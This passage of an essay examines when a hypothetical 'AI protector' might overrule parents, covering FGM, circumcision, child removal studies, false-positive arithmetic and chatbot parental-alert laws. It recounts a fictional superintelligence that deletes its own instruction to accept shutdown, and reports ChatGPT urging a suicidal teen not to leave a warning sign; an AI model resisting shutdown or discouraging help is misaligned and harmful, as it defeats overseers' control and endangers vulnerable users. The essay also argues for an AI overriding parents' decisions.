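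The bill's sponsor and seven other plaintiffs challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, arguing that it violates their cultural and religious freedom. Hearings began in December 2025, four months after a one-month-old girl bled to death from FGM. Fatty testified that people who want to practise FGM should be free to do so (Jawo, 2025, *Imam Fatty testifies at Supreme Court in landmark FGM case*). The case was still before the court in September 2026 (The Point, *Editors urged to uphold accuracy in reporting FGM case*).

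No Gambian elected the AI protector either, and it would look more foreign than any donor. It could avoid some of the anger by preventing cuts without punishing mothers, since the campaign for repeal took off only after the convictions. But if it stopped FGM in every village, it would disturb far more families than one court case did. It would need Gambian women to argue against FGM alongside it, and it might still meet furious resistance. It should act carefully because of that risk, but it should still save a baby who would otherwise bleed to death.

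### Circumcising boys

Supporters of repealing The Gambia's FGM ban say families should decide for their daughters. The Point's *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026) argues that parents have no right to consent to practices that harm children or "remove healthy body tissue". But circumcising boys also removes healthy tissue, and most countries allow it.

A German court briefly treated the religious circumcision of boys as a crime. In 2010 a doctor in Cologne circumcised a four-year-old at the request of his Muslim parents, and two days later the boy was in hospital with bleeding. Prosecutors charged the doctor, although he had made no surgical mistake. In May 2012, the Cologne Regional Court held that the parents' consent did not make the operation lawful. The judges thought that permanently changing the boy's body conflicted with his interest in choosing his own religion, and that his parents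 could have waited until he was old enough to decide. They acquitted the doctor because the law had been unclear.

Jewish and Muslim organisations protested. Jewish law calls for circumcision on the eighth day of life, so waiting is a large concession for Jews. That December, the German parliament voted 434 to 100 to let parents consent to the circumcision of a boy too young to decide for himself, as long as it follows proper medical practice and does not endanger his welfare. In the boy's first six months, a trained person chosen by a religious community may perform the circumcision instead of a doctor.

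Critics ask how a country can allow the circumcision of boys and forbid every form of FGM, when a type 4 prick removes nothing. In Re B and G, a 2015 care case, the English judge Sir James Munby reasoned that if type 4 FGM is significant harm, circumcision must be too. But he held that a reasonable parent may choose circumcision and not FGM, because circumcision has a recognised place in religion and some people believe it has medical benefits. Trials in Africa found that it reduced men's risk of catching HIV from women by more than half. But a four-year-old boy doesn't need that protection yet, and he could choose circumcision at sixteen.

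The same argument can be used to defend milder cutting of girls. In 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics suggested that doctors could offer a "ritual nick" to families who would otherwise have their daughters cut more severely, but it withdrew the suggestion about a month later. Health workers already carry out one in four cases of female genital mutilation, according to Global Issues' *One in four female genital mutilation cases now carried out by* (2025). WHO opposes their involvement. Some of these health workers believe it makes the procedure safer or is a first step towards ending it, but removing a girl's clitoris injures her even when a doctor does it under anaesthetic.

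The consistency argument is right about the mildest cases, but those involve few girls. In most cases, according to *The global prevalence of female genital mutilation/cutting*, the cutter removes flesh. An AI protector should judge a cut by what it does to the child, whatever the child's sex, and would then forbid nearly all FGM. Serious complications are rare when a competent person circumcises a healthy baby boy, so circumcision falls below the harm threshold and the decision stays with parents, though the AI protector could insist on a skilled circumciser and pain relief. Anyone who gives more weight to the boy's open future will reasonably disagree. A nick that heals without a trace also falls below the threshold. The best reason to forbid it is that parents could use it as cover for something worse, but that reason would be weaker if the AI protector could reliably tell the two apart.

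### Making a tradition safer

In Catalonia, teams build human towers up to ten levels high. A small child, often younger than ten, climbs over everyone's backs to the top, raises a hand and climbs down the other side. In 2006 a twelve-year-old, Mariona Galindo, died after falling from her team's tower in Mataró. The teams then adopted helmets for the children at the top. The helmets are light and padded, partly to avoid injuring the people below in a fall.

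It is hard to know how much the helmets have helped, because fatal falls were already so rare that many years without one would be weak evidence. A better measure would be head injuries per climb before and after the change. Still, a helmet changes the tradition very little. The child enjoys the climb, shares in the applause and can stop whenever she likes, so dignity of risk supports letting her do it. An AI protector might also notice before the team leader does that a tower is about to give way, and tell him to bring the children down.

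Child boxing in Thailand is harder to make safe because blows to the head are part of the sport, not accidents like falls from a tower. Some Thai children fight for money before they are ten. Anucha Thasako was thirteen when he died of a brain haemorrhage after a fight in 2018. He had reportedly fought about 170 times since he was eight. Thai researchers who scanned young boxers' brains found signs of damage and lower IQ scores among those who had boxed longest. Poverty could explain part of the difference in scores, but repeated blows to the head are a likely cause of the damage.

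Headgear would prevent some cuts and fractures, but it does not stop the brain from moving inside the skull. A better rule would ban blows to the head until adulthood but still allow training, ceremony and kicks to the body. A child fighter's winnings may feed his family, so he may find it hard to quit, and the adults who decide whether he fights also profit from it. An AI protector that took away those winnings should provide the family with another source of income.

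South Africa has tried to make initiation safer through its Customary Initiation Act of 2021, which requires initiation schools to register and boys to be at least sixteen and have a medical check first. Boys have continued to die, many at illegal schools. The AI protector could likewise ask the thirteen-year-old's parents to wait three years and let someone trained do the cutting at the usual place, with the elder presiding. He would still become a man in his friends' eyes, only later. If the elder refused every change and boys were still dying at his rite, the AI protector should keep the boy at home, even though he wants to go.

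### Hamilton Health Sciences v. D.H.

A tradition can also be dangerous because of what it replaces. In 2014, doctors at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, diagnosed leukaemia in J.J., an eleven-year-old girl from the Six Nations of the Grand River. They gave her a 90 to 95 per cent chance of a cure with chemotherapy and expected her to die without it. Her mother, D.H., stopped the treatment soon after it began and chose traditional medicine instead. When the local child protection agency declined to step in, the hospital asked a court to order it to intervene.

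Justice Gethin Edward refused. Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal rights, including practices that were central to a people's culture before Europeans arrived, and he found that traditional medicine was one of them. He held that this right did not depend on proof by Western medicine that the treatment worked.

Diekema would have reached the opposite result, because J.J.'s chances with chemotherapy were more than twice Colin Newmark's. But he would have focused on her survival, while Edward focused mostly on her people's rights. For more than a century, Canadian officials who were sure they knew better took Indigenous children from their parents and sent them to residential schools, where thousands died. A family with that history has good reason to distrust officials, but leukaemia is just as deadly for their child.

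In April 2015, after the parties had agreed on new wording, Edward clarified that the child's best interests are paramount and that the right to use traditional medicine must be consistent with them. By then J.J.'s cancer had returned and she was receiving both chemotherapy and traditional medicine. That combination had been available all along, and an AI protector should have offered it first. If her mother had still refused, the protector should have ordered the chemotherapy and left the rest of J.J.'s care to her family and its healers.

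### Whose culture it is

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need a culture of their own to make sense of the choices open to them, so a liberal state should help minorities keep theirs. He defended external protections, such as land rights, which shield a group from the majority's decisions. He rejected internal restrictions, which let a group limit the freedom of its own members. But he was reluctant to let a majority force liberal rules on a national minority, except to stop gross abuses such as slavery.

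The two can overlap, as they did in J.J.'s case. Edward's ruling protected the Six Nations from an outside hospital but also left one of their children without the treatment most likely to save her.

Susan Moller Okin made this kind of objection in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She pointed out that much of a culture is practised at home, where men often control women and girls, so a right given to the group may strengthen that control. Those who speak for a group are usually its older men. Okin wanted young women in particular to have a say, because older women may have a stake in the customs that once constrained them. The respected women who cut girls in The Gambia fit her description. Gambian women are also split almost evenly over whether FGM should continue, so an outsider who defers to "Gambian culture" has to choose which half to believe.

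Kymlicka has the better case on land, language and schools, where a powerful outsider could easily destroy a way of life by trying to improve it, but Okin's is stronger when a child might lose her life or part of her body. An AI protector could follow both by letting communities govern themselves in most things and speaking privately to the girls before accepting their elders' account of what the community wants.

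### Outsiders who think they know better

Mindplex's *Superintelligence and ethics* (2024) describes a fictional anthropologist, Eve, who lives among an isolated people called the Humanos. Every spring they sacrifice several children, and this year they tell her to offer her own son. Eve reasons that the Humanos know nothing of physics or biology and that their moral code is not universally valid. She may even call the police. The essay then describes a superintelligence called Asimov, which studies humans in the same way and notices that they praise honesty but tell white lies. When it learns that they plan to switch it off, it judges the plan barbaric and deletes its own instruction to accept being shut down.

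The essay is about an AI resisting control, but Eve's reasoning could also lead an AI to overrule parents. Her reasoning is weak where it appeals to the elders' ignorance. The sacrifices would be just as wrong if the elders were highly educated, and the harm to the children is what justifies calling the police. Like the states in Meyer and Pierce, an AI protector could not justify taking over by its greater wisdom alone.

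In Yudkowsky's science fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human crew discovers the Baby-Eaters, aliens who eat most of their own children and consider this the core of morality. The children are conscious and suffer terribly, so the crew wants to stop the practice. Then a far more powerful species arrives, the Super Happy People, who have abolished their own suffering. They are horrified that human parents let children feel pain, and they propose to alter both humans and Baby-Eaters. In return, they are willing to adopt some of the other species' values.

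Diekema's condition that most parents would accept the intervention doesn't help, because the answer depends on which parents are asked. Most Humanos would vote for the sacrifice, and most Super Happy parents would vote to end human pain. Comparing what each child loses works better. A sacrificed child loses everything and gains nothing, while a child who grazes her knee heals and may learn to slow down on gravel. The Super Happy People could reply that they can teach her this without the graze. If an AI protector ever learned to do the same, parents would have a weaker excuse for letting children get hurt. The AI could then offer parents the painless method and let them see how it worked for other people's children, but a grazed knee would still be too small a harm to justify forcing the method on them.

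## How often a protector would be wrong, and what its mistakes would cost

A good rule for overruling parents still does harm if the AI protector applies it to the wrong families. In most of the cases discussed so far, somebody already knew the facts. The doctors could see that the six-year-old was losing blood. But an AI protector responsible for millions of children would have to work out which ones were in danger. It would miss some, and it would wrongly identify some families as endangering a child (false positives). Child protection agencies already make both mistakes, and economists have measured what happens to some of the children these agencies remove from their homes.

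### How many families officials investigate

Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2016 that American officials investigate the families of 37.4 per cent of children before they turn eighteen. The figure was 53 per cent for Black children and about 10 per cent for Asian and Pacific Islander children. Kim's team used national records from 2003 to 2014 to work out the chance of an investigation at each age, then combined these into an estimate for a whole childhood, rather than following the same children for eighteen years.

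Officials confirm only a minority of these suspicions. In 2023, agencies responded to reports about 3,081,715 children and found that 546,159 of them, or about 18 per cent, were victims, according to the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA, 2025). CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) lists 532,228 victims for 2024, about two-thirds of them neglected, and 1,773 deaths. The number of victims has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, but Child Welfare Monitor argues in *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) that changes in state policy and practice affect these counts too much for them to show whether children are safer.

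The unconfirmed 82 per cent were not all false positives. Kim told Medical Xpress (2016) that children in unconfirmed cases face risks similar to those of children in confirmed ones. An investigator may have failed to find enough evidence. WashU's *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18* reports that Kim's team also found the share of children whom officials investigate to be close to the share of people who say they were maltreated as children. That is some reassurance about the total, but it does not show that officials investigate the right children, because they could match the total by picking families at random.

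### What removal does to children

Foster children do worse than other children in many ways, but many had already suffered at home, so the comparison can't show whether removal helped them. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) gets around this problem by using the way Illinois assigned cases. Most went to investigators in rotation, so whether a family got a strict or a lenient one was largely a matter of chance.

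Suppose strict investigators remove 25 of every 100 children and lenient ones remove 20. Later, 18 of every 100 children with strict investigators break the law, compared with 17 with lenient ones. If the investigators affect the children only by removing them, the five extra removals produce one extra offender. Removal therefore raises those five children's risk of breaking the law by 20 percentage points.

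Doyle studied Illinois children from families on welfare, aged five to fifteen when officials first investigated them. For children whose removal investigators might disagree about, he estimated that removal raised the chance of ending up in juvenile court by about 35 percentage points. Girls who were removed were also more likely to become teenage mothers, though that result was weaker. A follow-up, *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2008), found that such children were two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system in adulthood if officials had removed them.

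These estimates are very imprecise. Doyle put the loss in earnings at $1,296 a quarter, more than the $1,044 that the young people in his sample earned on average. He urged caution about the size of the effects and concluded only that large benefits from removal were unlikely for these children.

In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, Gross and Baron (2021) used the same method in Michigan and got the opposite result. They examined 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. Among children whose removal investigators might disagree about, removal cut the chance of another report of abuse or neglect from 25.5 per cent to about 12 per cent. Removed children also attended about ten more days of school a year, and their maths scores rose, though that result was less certain. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that removal in Michigan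 also substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that foster care differed between the states. Typical stays in Illinois were more than two years longer than in Michigan, and 45 per cent of foster children there lived in at least three homes, compared with 31 per cent in Michigan. Age may also matter. Doyle found most of the harm among children aged ten to fifteen, while Gross and Baron found most of the benefit among children aged ten and under. But Gross and Baron found only mixed evidence that differences in age or other characteristics explained the gap between the states.

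The Michigan gains mostly appeared after the children had gone home. Gross and Baron think the parents had improved, since they had received addiction treatment, parenting classes or other help, and a judge had to agree that the home was safe before the child returned. An AI protector might not achieve the same gains by offering help without removal, because Gross and Baron found little evidence that the services Michigan offered that way made a difference. Some parents may accept help only when they stand to lose a child, or the services may have been too weak.

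Removal can also be fatal. Helénsdotter (2025), in *Surviving Childhood*, compared Swedish children whose cases went to stricter or more lenient judges. Among children whose cases judges might decide differently, removal added 6.8 percentage points to a 1.8 per cent risk of dying by the year they turned nineteen. Most of the extra deaths were suicides in care. Helénsdotter also read the official investigations of unnatural deaths and found that poor care, such as interrupted psychiatric treatment, had contributed to more than half of the deaths. About half the children in her sample had been in trouble for their own behaviour, including crime and drug use, so her result may not apply to a neglected toddler. In Denmark, Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz (2022), in *Before and after out-of-home placement*, found that children's lives often improved after removal, but so did the lives of similar children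 who stayed at home.

Studies that compare strict and lenient officials cannot cover the clearest cases. If every investigator would remove a child whose father has broken her arm twice, there is no similar child left at home for comparison. Likewise, if no investigator would remove a child, there is no similar child in care. In Michigan, the decision to remove depended on the choice of investigator for only about 5 per cent of investigated children. The Illinois results therefore do not justify leaving a child with parents who are likely to kill her, nor do the Michigan results justify removing children from ordinary homes.

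### A computer that scores calls

The existing system most like an AI protector is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The county may hold hundreds of pieces of information about the people involved, including criminal records and earlier child protection cases, far too many to read for each call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the tool condenses them into one risk score. A person still makes the decision, but county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is among the highest.

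According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the score estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years, which is only an indirect measure of danger. Foster care is easier to predict than death or serious injury, because a single county has too few deaths to learn from. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes records of about 80,000 calls to the hotline over nearly eight years. But a computer trained on past removals learns which children officials removed, whether or not those removals were right.

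In a sample of more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, found that reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment at home. A tool that predicted removals in such a system could give a Black child a higher score than a white child in equal danger. But the gap was concentrated among children who really were at risk, so officials may be leaving some white children in dangerous homes. An AI protector that closed the gap only by removing fewer Black children could leave some of them in danger too.

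Screeners who use a racially biased tool may still treat Black and white families more equally than they did without it. In a 2019 evaluation of the Allegheny tool, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates narrowed after the county introduced it, mostly because screeners sent investigators to more white families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another study, which found that the tool's own recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding them. An AI protector that acted alone would have no screener to correct it.

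Screeners have caught other errors too. For a time, a technical fault made the tool produce some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones, even though the county had told them little about how the tool worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes screeners who thought the tool was unreliable and made a game of working out how it behaved.

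Virginia Eubanks, the best-known critic of such tools, argues in her book *Automating Inequality* that they draw too heavily on data about poor people. A mother who uses a public drug clinic leaves a record with the county, while one who pays for private treatment does not. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Allegheny County had an ethical analysis done before it launched the tool and an independent evaluation done afterwards. That is more care than many governments take, but it doesn't make the records any more equal. An AI protector could avoid the problem by collecting the same information about rich families, but it would then be watching everyone.

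*Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment at one agency that tested what happened when child protection workers could see a similar tool's scores. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the scores, although the workers did not simply follow them. In one case with scores of 8, 2 and 1, the workers noted that the family had already turned to a crisis centre, and they closed the report without an investigation. The result is encouraging for a tool that advises people who have information it lacks, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that decides by itself.

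### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The Allegheny tool scores only children whom somebody has already reported. An AI protector might check every child, which would make false positives a much bigger problem.

In a hypothetical country with 10 million children, 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are in grave danger from their parents' decisions. The AI protector's detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 9,500 of the children in danger and misses 500. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,990,000 safe children, or 99,900. Only 9,500 of its 109,400 flags, about 9 per cent, are correct.

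In general, if b is the share of children in danger, the share of flags that are right is:

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Because b is so small, the result depends mostly on specificity:

| Specificity | Children flagged correctly | Children flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
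| 99.99% | 9,500 | 999 | 90% |

It would be hard to know that a detector had reached 99.99 per cent. To be reasonably confident, testers would need to try it on about 30,000 families they knew to be safe and get no false alarms. Identifying those families would also be hard because, as Kim's point about unconfirmed cases implies, a family that investigators have cleared is not necessarily safe.

Even 99.99 per cent accuracy on safe children may not be enough if the AI protector checks every day. If each day's errors were independent, a safe child would have almost an even chance of being falsely flagged at least once before she turned eighteen. In practice, the errors would probably recur in the same unusual families, such as those with a sick child who bruises easily. Fewer families would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged dozens of times.

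The AI protector's flags could be right much more often if it checked only children it had some other reason to worry about. Suppose 2 per cent of reported children are in grave danger. Among 10,000 of them, the detector with 99 per cent specificity would flag 190 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. Checking only reported children would also leave most families alone, but it would miss children whom nobody reports, such as a baby in a faith-healing church.

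### Advice, a visit or removal

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what the AI protector does next. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is when p is greater than C / (B + C).

The values of B and C are matters of judgement, but some invented ones show how much the answer can change:

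- **Advice:** If a useful warning does 100 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the AI protector should send it whenever p is above about 1 per cent.
- **A visit:** If a necessary visit does 20 times as much good as a needless one does harm, p must be above about 5 per cent.
- **Removal:** If a needless removal does as much harm as a necessary one does good, p must be above 50 per cent.

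With these values, the detector with 99 per cent specificity is good enough for advice and visits, but even the one with 99.9 per cent specificity is not quite good enough for removal.

*AI Mismatches* contrasts Allegheny County's screening tool with Hello Baby, another of the county's AI systems, which is meant to get early help to families who need it. If Hello Baby picks the wrong family, the parents get an offer they don't need. An AI protector could make similar offers on weak evidence, as long as parents believed that refusing would not count against them.

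Needless visits do more harm. The Knickerbockers in Kansas moved house after two visits that led to no action. Still, 99,900 needless visits would be fewer than the United States makes now. Its agencies respond to reports about roughly 420,000 of every 10 million children each year and confirm maltreatment in about 74,000 cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because those agencies look for all kinds of neglect and abuse, while the imaginary detector looks only for grave danger. A protector that also looked for milder neglect would flag many more families, and vague neglect laws would increase the number further.

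The formula compares removal only with doing nothing, but the AI protector could visit the family first. Someone who thinks a needless removal is never as bad as a child's death might set B so high that the formula seems to allow removal at 9 per cent. That would mean taking more than ten safe children from their parents for every child in danger. Suppose a visit comes first, and the visitor recognises 95 per cent of the children in danger and clears 99 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 109,400 flagged children, 9,025 in danger and 999 safe ones would remain, so the AI protector would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The visitor would wrongly clear 475 children in danger, so the AI protector should keep checking on families after a visit.

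That calculation assumes the visitor makes up her own mind. Gross and Baron cite research showing that Michigan investigators often adjusted their answers to a risk questionnaire until the score matched what they already believed. A visitor who knows that a powerful AI suspects a father may read his nervousness as guilt. She should write down what she sees before she learns why the AI sent her, unless she needs to know the reason to protect the child.

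Some children are in too much danger to wait for a visit. If the AI protector has good reason to think that a father is about to shake his baby, it should stop him at once, even though it may be wrong. It could limit the harm of a mistake by holding the baby safely for an hour while someone checks, rather than placing her in foster care for 19 months, the average in Gross and Baron's study. When a child must leave home for longer, the Swedish deaths are a reason to examine the new home as carefully as the old one.

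## What AI systems already do between parents and children

Companies that run chatbots already have to decide when to tell parents that a child is in danger. The rules so far mostly give parents controls and alerts, and seldom overrule them. This helps children whose parents would step in if they knew, but it can make things worse for children who are afraid of their parents.

### How ChatGPT alerts parents

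Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it for months with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* reports that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged more than 300 of his messages as self-harm content. According to his family's lawsuit, nobody alerted his parents.

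OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how they work now. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off features such as image generation, and choose whether to filter out graphic content and romantic roleplay. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations.

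When OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may harm herself, trained reviewers decide whether to alert the parent. They also send alerts about possible eating disorders. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it closes a teenager's account over violent threats, a change announced in its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). An alert briefly describes the concern but does not quote the conversation.

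OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts would be false alarms, and said it would rather send them than stay silent. That is sensible for most families, because an awkward talk after a needless alert is far less serious than a death that an alert might have prevented. But some teenagers will confide less in ChatGPT once they know about the alerts, and the reviewers won't see what they hold back.

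Parents have less control than this suggests. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the safety alerts, though the parent gets a message. Parents also can't remove every protection. If they switch off the filter for sensitive content, OpenAI's other safeguards for teenagers stay on. Keeping those safeguards on is much milder than a court ordering a transfusion, because OpenAI is only declining to offer something, and parents can look for it elsewhere.

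### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father beats her. If her account is linked to his, he would get an alert that she may harm herself. He wouldn't see what she wrote, but he might guess and punish her for it. OpenAI's help page does not explain what reviewers do in such a case, though they may have unpublished instructions. The girl could unlink her account first, but her father would get a notification about that too.

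OpenAI already lets adults name a "Trusted Contact", whom it may notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide. If teenagers could do the same, she could name an aunt or a school nurse, and a reviewer who read about the beatings could alert that person instead of her father.

ChatGPT can also help the girl without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists four principles for users under eighteen, and one is to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources. For her, that might mean a teacher or a helpline. Before an AI protector contacts a child's parents, it should ask her which people she trusts, unless her life is in immediate danger.

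According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI contacts the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A father's message that he was going to hurt his daughter tonight would probably meet that test. It is less clear whether OpenAI would contact the police if the daughter described how he had hurt her last week, because the policy is mainly about users who may commit violence themselves.

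In 2025, OpenAI said it was still working out when to call emergency services for a teenager at risk of suicide if it could not reach a parent. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said calling the authorities might be "very reasonable" in that situation. But a rule that applies only when parents can't be reached would not protect the girl, because her father is easy to reach.

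Companies also deal with the problem by setting age limits. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Anthropic does not let anyone under eighteen use its chatbot, Claude, while ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot exclude children under thirteen. But children can lie about their age, so a company may not know that its chatbot is talking to a frightened twelve-year-old.

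American teachers and doctors must report suspected child abuse even when nobody is in immediate danger. A similar duty for chatbot companies would cover a girl whose father beat her last week. But teenagers also write stories, exaggerate and copy out song lyrics, which software could mistake for real accounts of abuse. If a chatbot had 10 million teenage users and its software wrongly flagged one in 500 each year, automatic reporting would send 20,000 needless reports to child protection agencies. These agencies already do not confirm maltreatment for about four in five of the children they investigate. A teacher who hears the same story can look for bruises and may know the family. A better rule would put the duty on the company's human reviewers, who would report only after reading the whole conversation.

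### California's laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (2025), covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the law's requirements. Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. None of the listed duties involves telling a parent.

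On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online, having vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). One of the 13, Adam's Law (SB 1119), which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine and replaces SB 243's special rules for minors. From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion chatbot, and independent auditors will check whether they comply (CalMatters, 2026).

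Adam's Law also makes parental alerts a legal duty. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, says a company must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if the company knows the child has already harmed herself. Time limits and limits on the chatbot's memory will apply by default, and only a parent can change them. Families can sue if a company fails to send a required alert.

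The press release mentions no exception for dangerous parents. Without one, a company that kept the fifteen-year-old's secret from her father could face a lawsuit, so it would probably send him the alert. The April version of a parallel bill, AB 2023, would have required companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent might be notified. That warning would at least let the fifteen-year-old decide what to write, though some children would then write nothing.

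Another of the September laws requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, to users under sixteen or to keep those users off their platforms. Newsom said that parents "can't compete" with the algorithms. Even if a mother is happy to let her fifteen-year-old scroll, there may now be no company that allows it. As with the child labour law in *Prince*, the state is limiting every parent's choice without showing that a particular child was harmed.

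### Who should supervise teenagers

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants parents to have the final say over how their children use AI. It describes J.F., an autistic boy in Texas whose parents had banned social media and blocked every app rated above 12+. The app store rated the chatbot service Character.AI 12+, so he was able to download it at fifteen. His family says in a lawsuit that its chatbots encouraged him to cut himself and suggested that killing his parents for limiting his phone time would be justified. His parents saw him change and searched his phone, but it took them months to find out why.

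The institute would link each child's account to a parent's by default. Parents could ask for weekly summaries or follow conversations closely. Companies would also have to publish how often children run into harm on their services and how well their safeguards work.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators have introduced a federal bill with a similar aim. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, children under thirteen could use AI chatbots only through a family account that a parent supervises. A teenager would need a parent's verified consent to open an account. If the parent consented but did not set up a family account, the safeguards would stay at their most protective settings.

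EFF objects that the bill would make every company build the same monitoring system for eight-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds. Companies would have to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of their teenagers. EFF warns that hackers would want these records and that family disputes could expose them. An American teenager as mature as J, the apprentice electrician, would need a parent's permission to ask a chatbot about his own operation, although EFF points out that a seventeen-year-old doesn't need it to borrow a library book.

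The library comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a book, can urge a boy to keep secrets from his mother. EFF is also a little unfair in calling the bill one-size-fits-all, since parents could adjust many of the settings. But the teenager would have no say in who reads her messages, and EFF is right that a full record is too much. Adam's parents needed to know that he was in danger, and an alert could have told them that without showing them every conversation. The institute took its cases from lawsuits that parents brought, so the cases were unlikely to include a child whose parents were the danger. If the girl whose father beats her described the beatings to a chatbot, a full record would let him read her account.

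The institute's proposed alerts are also crude because they would respond to words such as "depression" and "sex". A student could alarm her parents by asking about the Great Depression. If a boy asked whether he might be gay, his parents could find out before he was ready to tell them. OpenAI's alerts are the better model for teenagers because they depend on a human reviewer and leave out the transcript. Closer supervision makes sense for a seven-year-old, who needs less privacy and is less able to tell when a chatbot is misleading her.

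### What ten parents said about AI and play

Some parents don't want AI near their young children at all. For *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues interviewed ten American parents over Zoom for about an hour each. The researchers described a chatbot that could join in a child's make-believe, without specifying its details, and showed the parents storyboards of two situations in which the play might go wrong. They then sorted the answers into themes.

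Five parents were against their children using the AI. Two wanted to know how it worked before deciding, and three wanted to play along with the child and the AI. Nine feared that it would weaken their children's relationships with other people, especially if the children became attached to it. One wanted to avoid "having the robot be the best friend". Another said she would feel like "a guilty parent" if an AI did the pretending for her. Her worry fits Brighouse and Swift's view that a child becomes attached to a parent through this kind of unscripted time together.

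The parents still saw some uses for it. Several found pretend play exhausting and thought an AI could suggest ideas or keep a child busy while they did something else. A few thought a shy or autistic child could use it to practise talking to others, and one suggested having it disagree with the child to teach her to handle conflict.

Nearly all the parents expected to have to keep their children safe themselves, through time limits, filters and monitoring. One parent wanted an alert whenever the child left the agreed story or showed any negative or "overwhelmingly positive" feelings. Gray and colleagues think children need to play unobserved, and such alerts would leave little room for that. The parents also valued independence, and one wanted children to "grow their own muscles" by handling situations themselves.

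Interviews with ten people cannot show what American parents in general think. Nine of the ten had graduate degrees, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, and all were reacting to an imagined product. Oh and colleagues did not interview the children, who might have asked for more privacy.

### Helping a child and her parents decide on treatment

In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) propose using language models to help families understand a child's treatment. Their example is Emily, an invented eleven-year-old gymnast with a curved spine. Her doctors recommend surgery and her father agrees, but her mother wants to keep trying a brace. Emily fears losing her flexibility and goes quiet at appointments.

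At home, Emily asks a chatbot whether she will be able to carry her school bag after the operation, and it helps her write a list of questions for the surgeon. Her parents use it separately for their own concerns. The doctors read the transcripts and learn what each family member is worried about, and after several weeks the family chooses surgery. Real families may not agree so easily, and Allen and colleagues admit that parents could come away from the chatbot with opposite interpretations and argue more.

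They would have the chatbot record disagreements and flag cases that may need a court, but not settle disputes itself. It should also keep a mature minor's secrets from her parents if she asks. If a younger child asks for secrecy, the chatbot should alert the medical team and suggest that she talk to her paediatrician.

The chatbot would also look for signs of abuse or coercion, such as a child who asks to delete her answers after talking to her family, or a parent who won't let her use it alone. A doctor would then review the case, which is sensible because the doctor can meet the child before deciding whether to involve the authorities. But half the parents in the pretend play study opposed their children using AI, so a parent's refusal is weak evidence of abuse. Allen and colleagues say that any single sign may mean nothing and that the doctor should look for a pattern. However, a child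 under sixteen who is not a mature minor would need a parent's permission to use the chatbot at all, so an abusive parent could prevent her from using it.

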